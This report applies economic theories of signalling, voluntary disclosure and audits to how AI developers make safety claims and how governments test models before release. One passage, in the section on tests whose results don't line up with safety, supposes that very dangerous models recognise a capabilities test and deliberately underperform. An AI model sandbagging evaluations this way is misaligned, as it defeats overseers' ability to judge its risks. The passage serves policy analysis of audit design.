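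Suppose the employer expects only medium applicants to mention their grades. A medium applicant who mentions hers gets 700. If she keeps quiet, the employer takes her for high or low depending on the recommendation, and she gets 650 on average, so she does better by mentioning them. A high applicant gets 900 by keeping quiet, because she can rely on the recommendation, but only 700 by mentioning her grades. Low applicants also keep quiet, provided that lying would cost them at least 300, and the employer uses the recommendation to tell them from high applicants.

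The recommendation does not have to be so reliable. If it is wrong about a quarter of the high applicants and a quarter of the low ones, a high applicant still expects 712.5 from staying silent, slightly more than the 700 she would get by speaking. The outside information must separate high from low well while often confusing medium with low, and the applicant must not know in advance exactly what the employer will hear.

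A very safe developer that expects an audit could reason in the same way. It could leave the elaborate promises to developers with more to prove and rely on the test to show that its model is safe. The government would be wrong to treat its silence as a good or bad sign before seeing the result. Relying on the test is also risky for the developer, because a testing centre as small as the American one might not test its model before the release.

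Countersignalling can be harmful when the signal is useful in itself. In the job example, high applicants would stay silent even if mentioning their grades were worth up to 200 to them for other reasons. Some safety commitments both convey information and reduce risk, by obliging a developer to add safeguards or keep testing. If the safest developers avoid these commitments to look confident, the public loses the protection as well as the signal. Feltovich and colleagues also show that making a signal harder to send can lead the best senders to start using it. Once signalling is too hard for medium applicants, they stay silent too, so silence no longer sets the best applicants apart. The safest developers might therefore skip commitments that any middling developer can easily make.

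People can learn to countersignal. In a 1995 experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, subjects played a game with three types of sender, with and without extra information about the sender's type. Play started out almost identical in both versions. By the end, high types often stayed silent in the version with extra information and almost never did in the other. But the experimenters had chosen the numbers so that each version had only one equilibrium. In general, countersignalling is one of several possible equilibria, and there is always another in which better types send stronger signals.

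The employer in that model hears from the former boss whether or not she wants to. *Uninformative Advertising as an Invitation to Search* (Mayzlin and Shin, 2011) is closer to a discretionary audit, because the uninformed side decides whether to look. A firm's product has two attributes, each good or bad, and an advertisement can mention only one. A firm with one good attribute advertises it. A firm with two cannot distinguish itself that way, so it may run an advertisement that mentions neither. Consumers then cannot tell whether the product has two good attributes or none, and some will take the trouble to find out. The best firm benefits because it expects them to find good news. An average firm that tried the same thing could lose customers who discovered its product's bad attribute.

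In Mayzlin and Shin's model, a firm's silence prompts inspection by leaving the consumer in doubt. Doubt also makes an audit worthwhile under the cutoff of Bester and colleagues. But the best firm in the Mayzlin and Shin model stays silent only because an advertisement is too short for everything it has to say. A safety report has no such limit, so a developer with strong evidence on every risk can publish all of it. This explanation for silence therefore fits a launch announcement better than a full safety report.

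The accuracy of the outside information matters too. Daley and Green (2014), in *Market signaling with grades*, add a noisy grade to Spence's model and find that the types no longer fully separate if the grade is informative enough compared with the differences in their signalling costs. Their grade always arrives, as the result of a mandatory audit would. Such a test can also encourage disclosure. Weksler and Zik (2022), in *Informative tests in signaling environments*, show that a test can make a signal informative even when sending it costs every type the same, as with a flat registration fee, because a safe developer expects a better grade and so gains more from a good first impression.

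### One gatekeeper instead of many employers

In Bester and colleagues' model, employers compete for workers, so productive workers bear the cost of audits through lower wages. A developer that wants to release an AI model in a country faces a single government, which mainly decides whether to allow the release rather than how good an offer to make. Taxpayers usually pay for the audit, unless the government charges a fee.

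*Monopoly Pricing and Regulatory Oversight* (Banks, 1992) models a monopolist that alone knows its costs and proposes a price to a single regulator. The regulator sees the proposal and decides whether to hold a rate hearing, which is expensive but reveals the costs. After a hearing, the regulator can impose its own price; otherwise, the monopolist's proposal stands. The regulator decides case by case, without committing in advance to a rule for holding hearings. Banks finds that the probability of a hearing varies with the monopolist's true cost. Since the regulator sees only the price when it decides, the price must convey some information about the cost. Random checks that respond to what the firm does can therefore arise under monopoly as well as in competitive markets. However, the monopolist wants the price it proposes, while a safety commitment is a sacrifice that a developer makes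 to be believed. Banks's model thus supports the part of the argument about audits more than the part about commitments.

The audit cutoff has the same general form when there is only one gatekeeper. In the earlier example, the government loses 100 by releasing an unsafe model and 30 by holding back a safe one. Without an audit, it releases any model whose chance of being safe is above 77%. If a perfect audit costs 6, the government should buy it when that chance is between 20% and 94%. Below 20%, it does better to hold the model back untested, and above 94%, to release it untested.

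Now suppose that half of 100 developers are safe. If the government could not audit, it would hold back every model whose developer made no commitment, so safe developers would have to commit. If it can audit, there is an equilibrium in which all 50 safe developers and about three unsafe ones ask for release without any commitment, and the government audits at random. The safe developers get their release at no cost, whether or not they are audited. This makes the case for dropping the commitment even stronger than with competing employers, where a safe developer still bore a cost of 0.2. The case is weaker if an audit delays the release or puts trade secrets at risk, because a developer may prefer making a modest commitment to being audited.

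Theory gives conflicting answers on which developers would keep making safety commitments. According to Bester and colleagues, commitments survive cheap audits only when most developers are safe. *Testing the sender* (2021) models a single firm that chooses how thoroughly to test a worker after seeing the worker's signal. In that model, signals, which correspond to commitments, survive when the firm starts out doubtful about the worker. A doubtful firm tests more thoroughly as its opinion of the worker improves. Good workers are more likely to pass a thorough test, so they signal to improve that opinion. A firm that already thinks well of the worker tests less thoroughly as its opinion improves further. Bad workers benefit more from this than good ones and would copy any signal, so signalling stops and the firm has to rely on its tests alone.

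The difference matters for AI because government testers can choose to spend an afternoon or several months on an AI model, whereas an audit in Bester and colleagues' model reveals the truth at a fixed cost. *Testing the sender* is therefore the better guide on this point. It suggests that a little-known developer has more reason than a trusted one to make costly commitments, since it first has to persuade officials that its AI model deserves a serious test.

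Random audits may also be hard for a government to sustain. The government in these equilibria is indifferent about each audit, but it must audit at exactly the rate that keeps unsafe developers unsure whether they will be tested. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, studies a principal that can inspect an agent but cannot pay it. If the principal can commit fully in advance, it inspects some types at random. If it can commit less fully, its preferred equilibrium involves no randomness. If an agency stopped testing developers that make no safety commitments, it would encourage every unsafe developer to apply, and if it always tested them, it would need a far larger staff.

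Finally, the worker in the models has to convince only the employer, while a developer also has to convince customers, investors and other governments. If audit results stay secret, a safe developer may keep a public commitment to convince these other audiences even after the government has stopped relying on it.

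## How an expected audit changes the gain from exaggeration

A developer can overstate its model's safety without committing to anything, for example by describing a bad result vaguely or claiming more confidence than it has. If the audit is mandatory and everyone knows how accurate it is, the developer's claim matters only by influencing what the government believes when the audit result arrives. The developer is also unsure whether its model is safe. Its type is its private estimate of the chance that the model is safe.

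### Each side expects the audit to prove it right

Suppose a developer privately thinks its model has a 0.5 chance of being safe, but its claims have raised the government's interim belief to 0.8. The audit passes or fails the model and is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass would raise the government's belief to 0.97 and a fail would lower it to 0.31. The government thinks a pass has a probability of 0.74, so it expects its belief to still average 0.8 after the audit. The developer thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely, so it expects the government's belief to average 0.64. The developer's expected average would be 0.75 if the test were right 75% of the time, and 0.5 if the test were perfect.

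Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove the general result in *Information Validates the Prior*. If two people know they disagree and will see the same test result, each expects the result to move the other's belief, on average, towards their own but not past it. The more informative the test is in Blackwell's sense, the further each expects the other to move.

The theorem holds only on average, so a single result can still widen the gap. If the test above were right only two-thirds of the time, a fail would leave the developer at 0.33 and the government at 0.67, slightly further apart than before.

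When a model can only be safe or unsafe, the theorem always holds. With more than two grades of safety, it needs two conditions. First, one side must be more optimistic across the whole range, meaning that for any two grades, it gives the safer one a higher probability relative to the less safe one than the other side does. Second, the safer the model is, the more likely a better test result must be relative to a worse one.

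### Why developers exaggerate less

Kartik describes several drawbacks of exaggeration: someone may discover it later and impose a penalty, manipulating figures takes time and money, and many people dislike lying. To represent these drawbacks, suppose a developer reports a probability that its model is safe, and its payoff is the government's final belief that the model is safe minus five times the square of the exaggeration. An exaggeration of 0.1 then subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, and one of 0.2 subtracts 0.2.

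A slight exaggeration carries almost no penalty, so if the government took reports literally, every developer would exaggerate a little. The government therefore discounts what it reads. Because of this discount, a developer that reported honestly would look less safe than it is, so almost all developers exaggerate, even though this doesn't mislead the government. In this example, without an audit, a developer with an estimate of 0.5 reports 0.60, and the government correctly infers 0.5.

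Economists find these reports by asking what a developer would gain by appearing slightly safer than it is. If a developer at 0.50 copied the report of one at 0.51, the government's interim belief would rise by 0.01. The developer would keep that whole gain if there were no audit, but it expects to lose part of it in an audit because it knows the extra 0.01 is unjustified.

The share that it expects to keep depends on the audit's accuracy, q, and on a, the probability the developer gives to a pass. A tiny rise in the interim belief raises the belief after a pass by q(1 − q)/a² times as much, and the belief after a fail by q(1 − q)/(1 − a)² times as much. Weighting these by the chances of a pass and a fail gives

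share kept = q(1 − q) ÷ [a(1 − a)].

For a developer at 0.5, a is also 0.5, and the share is 4q(1 − q). The share is 75% if the test is right 75% of the time and 36% if it is right 90% of the time. Since a developer now gains less by copying a safer one, a smaller exaggeration is enough to deter copying, and reports fall throughout the range.

| Accuracy of the audit | Share of a small gain that the developer keeps | Report by a developer at 0.5 | Cost of exaggerating |
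|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100% | 0.60 | 0.050 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.58 | 0.029 |
| 90% | 36% | 0.54 | 0.007 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

Kartik and colleagues prove that a more informative audit lowers costs for every type of developer, provided that developers play the least-cost separating equilibrium. Every developer gains because exaggerating costs money and, on average, the government's belief will match the developer's true estimate however informative the audit is. The government also gains, because it can still infer the developer's estimate from the report equally well, and the audit adds information that the developer did not have.

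The government's interim belief is 0.5 whether the developer at 0.5 reports 0.54 or 0.60, so the developer discloses just as much either way. Someone who judged disclosure by how confident safety reports sound would see confidence fall after audits began and might wrongly conclude that audits had reduced disclosure. The government does learn less when safe developers drop their commitments, as in the model of Bester and colleagues. Kartik and colleagues also apply their theorem to cases where a sender can withhold evidence or decline tests. In those cases, an audit can change how much the government learns from the sender.

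The result depends on safer developers having a large enough cost advantage in making high claims. Otherwise, an accurate audit can lead safer and less safe developers to make the same claims, as Daley and Green found for noisy grades. With two types, they predict that everyone will make the same claim if the safe type is common enough, and that only some of each type will if it is not.

An audit that exposes false reports may also lead to fines, which would make exaggeration more expensive as well as less rewarding. In Kartik's model, reports approach the truth as the cost of lying becomes very large. *Truth and Deception* (2026), however, separates the cost of making an untrue statement from the cost of misleading someone, and finds that higher lying costs reduce the bias in a message but can also make it noisier. Fines for false statements could therefore make safety reports less inflated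 without making them more informative.

### When claims reach a ceiling

A developer cannot report a probability above 1, so the safest developers have little room to exaggerate. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, an earlier version of the same paper, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) study an equilibrium in which developers below some cutoff reveal their estimates and those above it all make the highest possible claim.

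Suppose developers' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the same costs as before. Without an audit, every developer above about 0.84 reports 1, and the government estimates that each of them has a 92% chance of being safe. With an audit that is right 90% of the time, only those above about 0.90 report 1. The developers between 0.84 and 0.90 now reveal their estimates, so the audit increases disclosure in this case.

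A developer whose estimate is 0.84 can pass for one whose estimate is 0.92 by making the highest claim. As with any exaggeration, the developer expects the audit to undo part of it. This reduces the gain, so the developer does better with a lower report that reveals its estimate and costs less.

The same reasoning applies if the independent information comes from someone with an interest in the outcome. Suppose a campaign group has its own evidence about the model and wants the government to think the model is dangerous. The more the group's report reveals, the less the developer gains from exaggerating, and vice versa. According to Kartik and colleagues, each side then reveals more when the other does. If the campaign group had more to lose by exaggerating, both its report and the developer's would be more informative.

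### Release decisions and other uneven payoffs

These results assume that a developer's payoff rises in proportion to how likely the government thinks the model is to be safe. That may be roughly right if the government gradually eases its conditions as its opinion improves, but a release decision is usually yes or no. In the earlier example, the government releases a model only if it thinks the model is more than 77% likely to be safe.

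Without an audit, a developer at 0.6 could guarantee release by persuading the government that its model is just above the release threshold. With an audit that is right 90% of the time, a government whose interim belief is between 0.27 and 0.97 releases the model if it passes. The developer at 0.6 is already in that range, so a modest exaggeration gains it nothing.

A developer at 0.2 has the opposite incentive. With the audit, it only has to raise the government's belief to 0.27, rather than 0.77, to have a 26% chance of passing and getting its release. A small exaggeration that would be pointless without the audit is therefore worth trying. The government would anticipate this and discount such reports, but the audit still moves the temptation to exaggerate from fairly safe developers to fairly unsafe ones.

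Kartik and colleagues give a smoother example in which an expected audit makes every type exaggerate more. The sender's payoff is the odds that it is safe, so moving from 98% to 99% is worth far more than moving from 50% to 51%. For a developer at 50%, an audit that is right 90% of the time makes a small exaggeration about 4.6 times as valuable as it would be without the audit, because a pass would multiply the benefit by nine. A developer selling to hospitals or banks that insist on near certainty of safety might have a payoff like this. If the payoff is instead the logarithm of the odds, the audit has no effect on the gain from a small exaggeration.

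### Tests whose results don't line up with safety

Sandbagging can break the theorem's condition on tests. For example, harmless models might fail a test of dangerous capabilities because they can't do the tasks, while moderately dangerous models complete them and very dangerous models recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Both harmless and very dangerous models would then get low scores.

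Suppose a developer is almost sure that its model is very dangerous, while the government thinks it is either harmless or moderately dangerous. The developer expects a low score on the audit, which would nearly convince the government that the model is harmless. So it expects the audit to move the government's belief away from its own, even though the test is more informative than no test in Blackwell's sense. Kartik and colleagues show that a test like this can as much as double the gain from passing for a slightly safer type, so senders (here, developers) exaggerate more. Before relying on an audit to restrain developers' claims, a government needs to know whether the most dangerous models can pass it.

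### When the government reads claims imperfectly

The analysis so far assumes that the government can infer each developer's estimate from its report. In practice, officials may misjudge how much effort went into a safety report or how demanding a commitment is. Such noise can increase the effort that signalling takes. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Noisy signaling*, predicted that high types who want to stand out will spend more on signalling as noise increases, and confirmed this in an experiment.

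Noise in the signal also changes the effect of an audit. Truyts (2012), in *Stochastic Signaling*, studies a sender of high or low quality whose costly signal reaches the receiver with random error. The receiver also sees the result of an independent test. A more accurate test makes both types signal less if the receiver's prior belief that the sender is of high quality is above a certain threshold, and more if it is below. Truyts proves this for tests that are correct at most about 93% of the time.

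Suppose the government gives a model only a 5% chance of being safe. If a favourable reading of the developer's safety report multiplies the odds of safety by five, it would raise that chance to 21%, a gain of 16 points. If the model had also passed a test that is right 90% of the time, the same reading would raise the government's belief from 32% to 70%. A safe developer expects to pass, so with the test its average gain from a favourable reading rises to 35 points, which gives it reason to put more effort into its report. Unsafe developers then put more effort into their reports too, so that they remain hard to distinguish from safe ones. If the government started at 80% instead, the test would cut the safe developer's average gain from 15 points to 6.

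In the model without noise, a developer that exaggerates a little more than the government expects looks safer than it is, and the audit corrects this. With noise, the government always underrates a developer that knows its model is safe, because the government is never quite sure that it is. The audit raises the government's estimate, and a better report can add to the effect. A little-known developer might therefore put more into its safety case when it expects a good test, and a trusted one might put in less.

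A more accurate test can leave the government less well informed. The government learns more from noisy signals when safe and unsafe developers behave more differently. Truyts shows that a better test can shrink this difference if it leads safe developers to cut back sharply on signaling while unsafe ones hardly change. For some parameter values, this loss outweighs the information the better test adds. Weksler and Zik likewise find that a receiver may prefer the less informative of two tests. In their model, how much senders' signals reveal depends on how informative the test's high grades are compared with its low ones. A government choosing an audit should therefore consider how reliable a pass and a fail each are, as well as the audit's overall accuracy.

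## Test results that a developer can seek, publish or withhold

A developer decides whether to run a test, and then whether to publish or withhold the results. An expected audit affects both decisions. If the developer publishes hard evidence, such as a test record that others can check, it has little room to exaggerate.

### Why silence looks bad

Grossman and Milgrom set out the argument for unravelling in separate papers in 1981. Suppose every developer has a test result that measures its model's safety exactly, on a scale from 0 to 1, and all values are equally common. If nobody published, the government would estimate 0.5 for every model, so developers above 0.5 would publish. The estimate for the rest would then fall to 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would publish too, and this would continue until only the least safe developer had nothing to gain by publishing. If this always happened,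 a government could learn everything developers know about their models' safety without auditing anyone.

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) showed that unravelling stops early when publishing is costly. Suppose publishing costs 0.1 on the same scale. A developer at 0.2 that publishes is left with 0.1. If everyone below 0.2 stays silent, the government estimates 0.1 for each, so the developer at 0.2 does just as well by staying silent. The least safe fifth of developers therefore publish nothing.

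Unravelling also stops early when the government cannot tell whether a developer has any evidence, a point Dye made in 1985. Dye's later article, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017), explains that sellers who say nothing may have nothing to report, so sellers with bad enough news can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers with no news. Suppose publishing is free but only half of developers have a result. The government then judges silence less harshly, and 41% of the developers with a result withhold it. If 90% of developers had a result, only 24% of those would withhold it. Developers should therefore publish more of their results when the government knows which tests they have run, as long as they would have run the tests anyway.

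### Whether publishing or hiding costs more

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) examines how one source of evidence affects what another discloses. In the paper's model, several senders may each have hard evidence about a question with two possible answers, such as whether an AI model is safe, and each wants to push the decision maker's belief in a particular direction. Publishing evidence may be costly, for example because it requires legal review or reveals a trade secret. Hiding evidence may also be costly, because an auditor or whistleblower may reveal it later. The paper cites the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

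When the decision maker has another source of information, each sender discloses less if publishing costs more than hiding, and more if hiding costs more. If neither costs anything, the other source does not change what a sender discloses.

If publishing is burdensome, a developer that is only just willing to publish must have a safer model than the government assumes a silent developer has. Otherwise it would not take on that burden. Each side expects new evidence to move the other towards its own view, so this developer expects an audit to raise the government's estimate of its model's safety if it stays silent. That makes silence more attractive. If hiding is burdensome, the developer that is only just willing to publish has a less safe model than the government assumes a silent developer has. It expects an audit to lower the government's estimate, which makes silence less attractive.

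The next table shows the share of developers with a test result who withhold it. The figures are an illustration made for this report, not taken from the paper. They assume that half of developers have an exact result and that the audit either reveals how safe a model is or reveals nothing.

| Chance that the audit reveals the model's safety | Publishing costs 0.05 | No costs | Hiding costs 0.05 |
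|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 47% | 41% | 37% |
| 50% | 52% | 41% | 32% |
| 75% | 63% | 41% | 23% |
| 90% | 100% | 41% | 0% |

Most of the paper is about senders with a stake in the outcome, whereas an audit is a neutral source of information. But Kartik and colleagues say their analysis applies equally to one strategic sender alongside any other source of information. In their 2019 paper, they had already concluded that better external information can leave the receiver worse off when disclosure is costly. The effect has the same direction if the other source reports after the sender, as an audit usually would.

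However, the audit's errors must be independent of the developer's. An audit that reran the developer's own benchmark would probably repeat its mistakes. When Kartik and colleagues assume that two senders have exactly the same evidence, senders with opposing interests instead disclose less than they would alone, even if publishing is free. The main results also assume that a sender's payoff rises in proportion to the decision maker's belief, which does not hold for a yes-or-no release decision.

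When publishing is costly, hearing from a second sender can leave a decision maker worse off, because the senders may disclose less. In one example by Kartik and colleagues, each sender has an 80% chance of having evidence, and publishing it costs 0.36. The evidence can put the probability that the decision maker is estimating at 0%, 30%, 70% or 100%. A lone sender that wants the estimate to be high publishes a result of 70% or 100%. If an opponent with the opposite aim can also publish, the first sender publishes only a result of 100% and the opponent only a result of 0%. The decision maker's average squared error then rises from 0.1864 to 0.19. Raising the cost of publishing to 0.38 can undo this loss, although a higher cost never helps the decision maker when there is only one sender.

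### Audits that replace published results

The loss in that example is 2%, but it can be far larger. The following example is also constructed for this report. As before, every developer knows its model's safety exactly, all safety values between 0 and 1 are equally common, and publishing costs c = 0.1. An audit reveals the safety of a silent developer's model with probability a and otherwise reveals nothing.

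Developers below some cutoff t stay silent. If the audit reveals nothing about one of them, the government estimates its safety at t/2, the average for the group. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

t − c = at + (1 − a)t/2, so t = 2c ÷ (1 − a).

If the audit reveals nothing, the government's mean squared error about a silent developer is t²/12. A share t of developers stay silent, and the audit reveals nothing with probability 1 − a, so the mean squared error across all developers is (1 − a)t³/12.

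| Chance that the audit reveals a silent developer's safety | Developers that stay silent | Government's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 20% | 0.0007 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.0027 |
| 75% | 80% | 0.0107 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.0083 |
| 99.2% | 100% | 0.0007 |

An audit that succeeds 75% of the time multiplies the government's error by 16, because developers publish less. If they had kept publishing as before, the same audit would have cut the error to a quarter of its starting level. Once the success rate reaches 80%, no developer publishes, so better audits can't reduce publishing any further and the error starts to fall. It drops below its starting level only when the audit succeeds more than 99.2% of the time.

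Developers gain from audits on average. The government's estimates always average 0.5 across developers, so developers as a group can gain only through lower publishing costs. These costs average 0.08 per developer without audits and 0.02 with an audit that succeeds 75% of the time. The government would do better to promise never to audit, even if its audits were free. Kartik and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a decision maker who can get a limited amount of free information.

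Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, find less cause for concern when publishing is free. In their model, the manager of a public company may have news about it, and a financial analyst may discover and publish the same news. The analyst's presence leads the manager to disclose less if the analyst mostly finds what the manager already knows, and more if the analyst mostly finds what the manager doesn't know.

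The effect comes from what investors conclude when neither the manager nor the analyst reports anything. If the analyst can find only news that the manager already has, investors who hear nothing from the analyst think it more likely that the manager has no news either, so they are less suspicious of the manager's silence. Suppose half of developers have a test result, and an audit has a 75% chance of finding it but can't find anything else. The share of developers with a result who withhold it would rise from 41% to 47%. If the audit could instead find results only when the developer had none, the share would fall to 31%. By this reasoning, auditors who only read a developer's internal test records discourage publication, while auditors who run tests that the developer hasn't run encourage it.

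In either case, Frenkel and colleagues prove that the public is better informed, as measured by the average squared error. The developers that stop publishing because of the audit have models about as safe as the government assumes a silent developer's to be, so their silence makes its estimates only slightly less accurate. When publishing is costly, these developers have safer models than the government assumes. In the example with c = 0.1 and an audit that succeeds 75% of the time, a developer whose model has a safety level just below 0.8 stays silent, and the government estimates that level at 0.4 if the audit fails. The large increase in error comes from developers like this one, whose models are much safer than the government thinks.

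### Penalties for hiding results

Now suppose that a developer pays a penalty p whenever an audit exposes a result that it kept back. The share of developers that stay silent becomes

2(c − ap) ÷ (1 − a).

Every developer publishes once the expected penalty, a times p, exceeds c. If c = 0.1 and an audit succeeds half the time (a = 0.5), any penalty p above 0.2 is enough.

A smaller penalty can still determine whether better audits increase or reduce disclosure. Better audits reduce disclosure if p is below c and increase it if p is above c. If p equals c, a fifth of developers stay silent however good the audit is. For example, an audit that succeeds 75% of the time raises the silent share from 20% to 50% if the penalty is 0.05, and lowers it to 8% if the penalty is 0.12.

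Publishing a test result takes staff time and legal review, and a full test record may show competitors how an AI developer gets the best performance out of its model. A record of a biological or cyber test may also show attackers which requests work. The disadvantages of publishing therefore probably vary widely between tests, and they may be greatest for tests of the dangerous capabilities that governments most want to know about.

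Legal penalties, such as those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, make up part of p. Going by the example, with a $1 million penalty, audits would encourage publication only if state officials learned what the audit found and publishing cost the developer less than $1 million. The cost of legal review may be below that amount, but the loss of a trade secret worth tens of millions would not be.

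A government can also reduce what a developer loses by publishing. It can let developers redact trade secrets and hazardous detail, but the redacted parts may be the ones that matter. Or it can accept complete results in confidence, which keeps them from rivals and attackers but leaves the public uninformed. In the example without penalties, halving this loss, c, would exactly offset the effect that an audit with a 50% success rate has on disclosure.

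The example assumes that every silent developer is hiding something, but an audit that finds a danger does not prove that the developer knew about it. Frenkel and colleagues extend their model by adding a penalty for managers who stay silent when the analyst publishes. The penalty grows with investors' suspicion that the manager was hiding the news. It leads managers to disclose more, but never to full disclosure. The effect is strongest when the analyst tends to find what managers already know, because a report is then stronger evidence that the manager hid something. If auditors read a developer's internal records, its silence can therefore look more innocent when they find nothing and more suspicious when they find something.

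Penalties for withholding bad news can also reduce how much good news firms publish. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds this effect for a firm that risks a lawsuit if it fails to disclose unfavourable information. If investors expect the firm to reveal bad news, they take silence as a good sign, so the firm has less reason to pay to publish good news. A government that introduced such a penalty for AI developers might see fewer clean safety reports and wrongly conclude that developers had become more secretive.

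### Do developers look for bad news?

A developer can avoid a penalty for concealing a test result by not running the test, and the prospect of an audit can make this more attractive.

Evidence leaves beliefs unchanged on average, and *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) applies this rule to the decision whether to test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and the developer can run a test that is right 90% of the time. If the developer has to publish the result, the government's estimate will become 90% or 10%, which still averages 50%, so a developer that cares only about that estimate would not pay anything for the test.

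Testing becomes worthwhile if the developer may hide a bad result. Suppose 50 of 100 developers run the test, and the 25 that get bad results hide them. The government can't tell these 25 from the 50 that didn't test, so it gives each of the 75 silent developers a 37% chance of having a safe model. Publishing a good result raises that estimate to 90%, while hiding a bad one leaves it at 37%. Developers that run the test therefore average 63%, about 27 percentage points more than those that don't.

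An audit with a 50% chance of revealing whether the model is safe would reduce the developer's gain from testing to 13 points. A developer hiding a bad result knows that its model is probably unsafe, so it expects the government's estimate to average 23% instead of 37%. A developer that has not run the test still thinks its model has an even chance of being safe, so it expects an average of 43%. A 20-point penalty for hidden results that the audit exposes would reduce the gain further, to 8 points. If the audit were certain to reveal the truth, the developer would gain nothing from testing.

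Xu and Suen explain that a second source of information leaves a sender worse off with bad news and better off with no news, so senders investigate less. The decision maker then has more reason to believe that a silent sender knows nothing, which makes hiding bad news more attractive again. Xu and Suen show that the decision maker can be worse off with two sources than with one. A later paper, *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017), proves that experts whose payoffs are proportional to the decision maker's belief gather less information when others gather more.

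Laws that require developers to publish their results can discourage testing in the same way. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, find that a seller will test and disclose the results when disclosure is voluntary, but may not test when it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers may suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller has to test and disclose to remove that suspicion. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers infer that a silent seller has not tested, and they treat its product as average.

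Dahm, González and Porteiro showed in 2009, according to Xu and Suen, that forcing drug companies to disclose clinical trial results will deter them from conducting trials. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, agree that firms learn more about their products' risks when they may keep quiet about bad results. Mandatory disclosure is clearly better for a given amount of information, but the extra information firms gather under voluntary disclosure could make society better off overall.

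More testing is not always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of a thing from information that only reveals its value in advance. In that model, voluntary disclosure leads to more investigation than is good for society, and it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* limits this conclusion to cases where sellers and buyers know equally little before the seller investigates. If sellers already know more than buyers about their assets, as AI developers do about their models, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome.

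Shavell's distinction matters for AI because a developer can use a safety test to find and fix a flaw before an audit, as well as to predict the audit's result. The prospect of an audit then makes testing more valuable, an effect that the models of Xu and Suen and of Matthews and Postlewaite leave out. An expected audit is therefore most likely to discourage tests for problems that the developer doesn't know how to fix or couldn't fix in time for the release.

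A government could also require developers to test their models, as the EU does for those with systemic risk. But requiring a test is easier than ensuring that the developer searches thoroughly for problems.

### When the government can see who tested

A government might ask developers to show which tests they have run, so that it could tell whether a silent developer has no results or is hiding them. This helps if the results already exist, but it may lead developers not to run the tests. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) models a sender that can design any test, with more detailed tests costing more. The sender can then pay a fee to have the result certified, or say nothing.

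If the receiver can see what testing the sender does, the sender does none, because testing costs money and cannot raise the receiver's belief on average. The receiver can then see that the sender has no bad result to hide. If testing is secret, the receiver cannot be sure that no bad result is being hidden. A sender that expected the receiver to assume it had run no test would then be tempted to test secretly and publish only a good result. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the receiver never does better when testing is visible and sometimes does worse.

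A moderate publication fee can also help the receiver. If certification were free, the sender would gather no evidence and get that lack of evidence certified. In one example, Whitmeyer and Zhang assume that all levels of quality are equally common and that a test costs 0.4 times the square of how far its result moves the estimate of quality from the average. The sender then gathers evidence only when the fee is between 0.1 and 0.4. This complicates the case for making publication as cheap as possible.

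These results hold only if the receiver is willing to treat an untested product as average. A government that blocks the release of untested models gives developers a strong reason to test openly, because they could not release their models otherwise.

Even developers that test may choose not to learn much. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, a sender whose tests are secret learns at most whether its product is good enough to be worth certifying, unless further detail is free. If safety were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing cost 0.1, a developer would find out only whether its model was above 0.2, even if more detail cost almost nothing. The government's mean squared error in estimating safety would then be 0.043, compared with 0.0007 if every developer knew its exact result.

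If developers publish such crude results, audits become useful again. Suppose the government audits every developer, with a 75% chance of learning each model's exact safety. The share of developers that stay silent still rises from 20% to 80%, but the government's error falls by three-quarters, to 0.011, because the audit now also adds detail about models whose developers published. The sixteenfold increase in the earlier example therefore occurs only if developers have very precise results and would publish them without the audit.

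DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, likewise expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate when sellers choose what to test. They find that a social planner could better inform the market and reduce wasteful spending on tests by raising the passing standard.

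## Evaluations designed by the developer when the government can look further

A developer that must fix an evaluation's design in advance and report the outcome can still choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out the best design for a party in this position. The paper assumes that both sides start with the same information, so the developer does not yet know whether its AI model is safe. If it did, its choice of test would itself be evidence about the model's safety.

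The example of a prosecutor and a judge in "Bayesian Persuasion" also applies to a developer and a government. Suppose both think that a model has a 30% chance of being safe, and the government approves it if that chance is at least 50%. A test that reveals nothing never wins approval, and a perfect test wins it 30% of the time. The best test for the developer passes every safe model and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass, and 40 unsafe ones fail. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval, so the developer wins approval 60% of the time. The government knows that the developer designed the test for this purpose, but it still has no reason to reject a model that passes.

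The government gains nothing from such a test. Without the test, it would reject every model and be right about 70 in 100. With the test, it correctly approves the 30 safe models and rejects 40 of the 70 unsafe ones, so it is again right about 70.

The government rejects a model only when it is certain the model is unsafe, and it is indifferent between approving and rejecting the models it approves. If some safe models failed, the developer could let them pass, which would win more approvals and make a pass more convincing. If the government strictly preferred to approve the models that passed, the developer could pass a few more unsafe ones and still win approval.

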